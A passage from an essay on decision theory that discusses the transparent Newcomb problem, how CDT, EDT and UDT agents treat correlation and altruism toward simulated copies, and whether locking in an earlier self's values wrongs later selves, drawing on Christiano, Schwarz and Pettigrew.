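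At the boxes, neither version transfers anything to the other, and fixed values help only by changing which version is likely to exist. Whether a "mixture" of the two versions' values favors leaving the small box therefore depends on how the versions are weighted. If we weight them equally and count what each gets if it exists, leaving the small box scores ½ × $10,000 + ½ × $0 = $5,000 and taking it scores ½ × $11,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $6,000, so the mixture favors taking it. The mixture favors leaving it only if the weights change with the policy, from mostly empty boxes under taking to mostly full ones under leaving. The earlier self's values do work like that. But a full-box version who doesn't count a greater chance of existing as a benefit would see no benefit in the arrangement and would not recognize it as a compromise.

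### Why correlation fails beside an open box

The empty-box version might be almost certain that the full-box version would make the same choice. Before the agent looks, this matters a great deal because it bears on how likely the big box is to be full. Once they have seen that it is empty, leaving the small box may still be good evidence that they would have left it beside a full one, but they no longer gain anything from being that sort of person. Even if the correlation is perfect, they get $0 if they leave the small box and $1,000 if they take it.

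Christiano's midnight creature faces the same difficulty. He had suggested that on Tuesday it might help its Wednesday self if it believed its decisions were correlated with those it made on Monday. It might also repay Monday's preparations if its Monday self could predict whether it would. A commenter objected that this wouldn't move an ordinary follower of EDT who already knew how helpful the Monday creature had been. On Tuesday it would know whether the tools were in the shed, and helping its Wednesday self would give it no new evidence about that. Christiano agreed that such cooperation works only for followers of UDT, or for creatures who are unsure whether they are only imagined.

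Correlation between the versions' choices is more useful when they already share a goal, such as money for the same charity, and treat their choices as settling the forecast. Each may still expect the other to take the small box, which can lead both to take it. They can avoid this bad equilibrium if one version's leaving the small box is evidence that the other would leave it too.

### Caring about someone else

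Concern for other people can solve some of these problems under any decision theory. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the example of a prisoner, Twinky, and her clone. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish Twinky who follows CDT confesses. If she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimize their total. Her silence cuts that total from ten years to two if the clone is silent, and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses, so even under CDT she can't do worse by staying silent.

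Schwarz thinks evolution could have produced cooperative people this way without giving them FDT. He says that a designer who wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours should build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both boxes in the transparent problem, he says, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

He is right about the usual version of the problem, since nobody in the actual world gains when a person leaves $1,000 beside an empty box. The verdict changes if the predictor simulates people. Suppose someone who sees an empty box has an even chance of being the simulated copy, expects that they would leave the small box beside a full one, and values a dollar for the real person at a fraction a of a dollar for themselves. If they follow CDT, leaving the small box is worth

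½ × 9,000a − ½ × 1,000 dollars,

which is positive if a is above 1/9. So they don't need to love the real person as themselves. It is enough to care about a dollar in the other's pocket as much as about 12 cents in their own.

If the predictor relies on bowling scores, there is no such person to help. To cooperate, the altruist must then care about people in a world that never came about, or about something in the act itself. Schwarz, replying to a reader of his post on binding, observed that real people care about integrity and reputation as well as money. Someone who would rather give up $1,000 than break a promise to their earlier self will leave the small box under CDT or EDT, and a predictor who knows this about them will usually fill the big one. As with binding, they need to have this character before the prediction. If they develop it only after seeing that the big box is empty, they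 give up $1,000 and get nothing they wanted beforehand.

### Whose values are they?

The commenter who compared locking in the earlier self's values to brainwashing was objecting on ethical grounds. We don't think it's altruistic to keep contraception from people to save them from sin, because that isn't what they want. The commenter thought we should by default respect what others value, partly because people who override others' preferences can expect others to try to override theirs.

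Christiano largely agreed. He thinks a creature whose values change should respect its predecessors and successors much as it respects other agents, and perhaps somewhat more because they are similar. He finds the question harder when the creature's actions affect whether its successors will exist. He leans towards being generous about the ways human values have drifted over the past few millennia, since we could have been in our ancestors' or descendants' place. He is inclined to be more cautious about new kinds of change. But he thinks the boxes are an unusually clear case for keeping one's values, because those values are already a reasonable compromise among the possible future selves.

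This distinguishes the person at the boxes from the midnight creature. On Monday the creature cares only about art and gives joy no weight, so freezing its Monday values would sacrifice Tuesday's joy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that they have no large, lasting concerns. The person at the boxes isn't like that, because before looking they care what happens to the version who sees an empty box, even though their plan leaves that version with nothing.

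But we can care about someone without giving them a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew discusses choices that may change what a person values, such as whether to adopt a child. He argues that the chooser should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values, rather than as a unified person. In the Newcomb problem, the earlier self can claim to speak for such a collective, but it set the terms alone, and the version that sees an empty box would reject them.

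DiGiovanni allows the earlier self to fix the later one's choice, but time-slice rationality leaves open whether one self wrongs another by controlling them.

The commenter called fixing a person's values brainwashing, but binding seems to treat the later self worse. A bound person may want the $1,000 in front of them and be unable to pick it up. A person who has kept their earlier values doesn't want it on those terms, so no wish is frustrated. The contraception example involves people who already exist and have their own desires, while the earlier self can prevent the selfish empty-box version from ever existing. Whether preventing that version is a kindness or a more thorough way of overruling them depends on whether a person can wrong someone by ensuring that they never have the desires they would have had.
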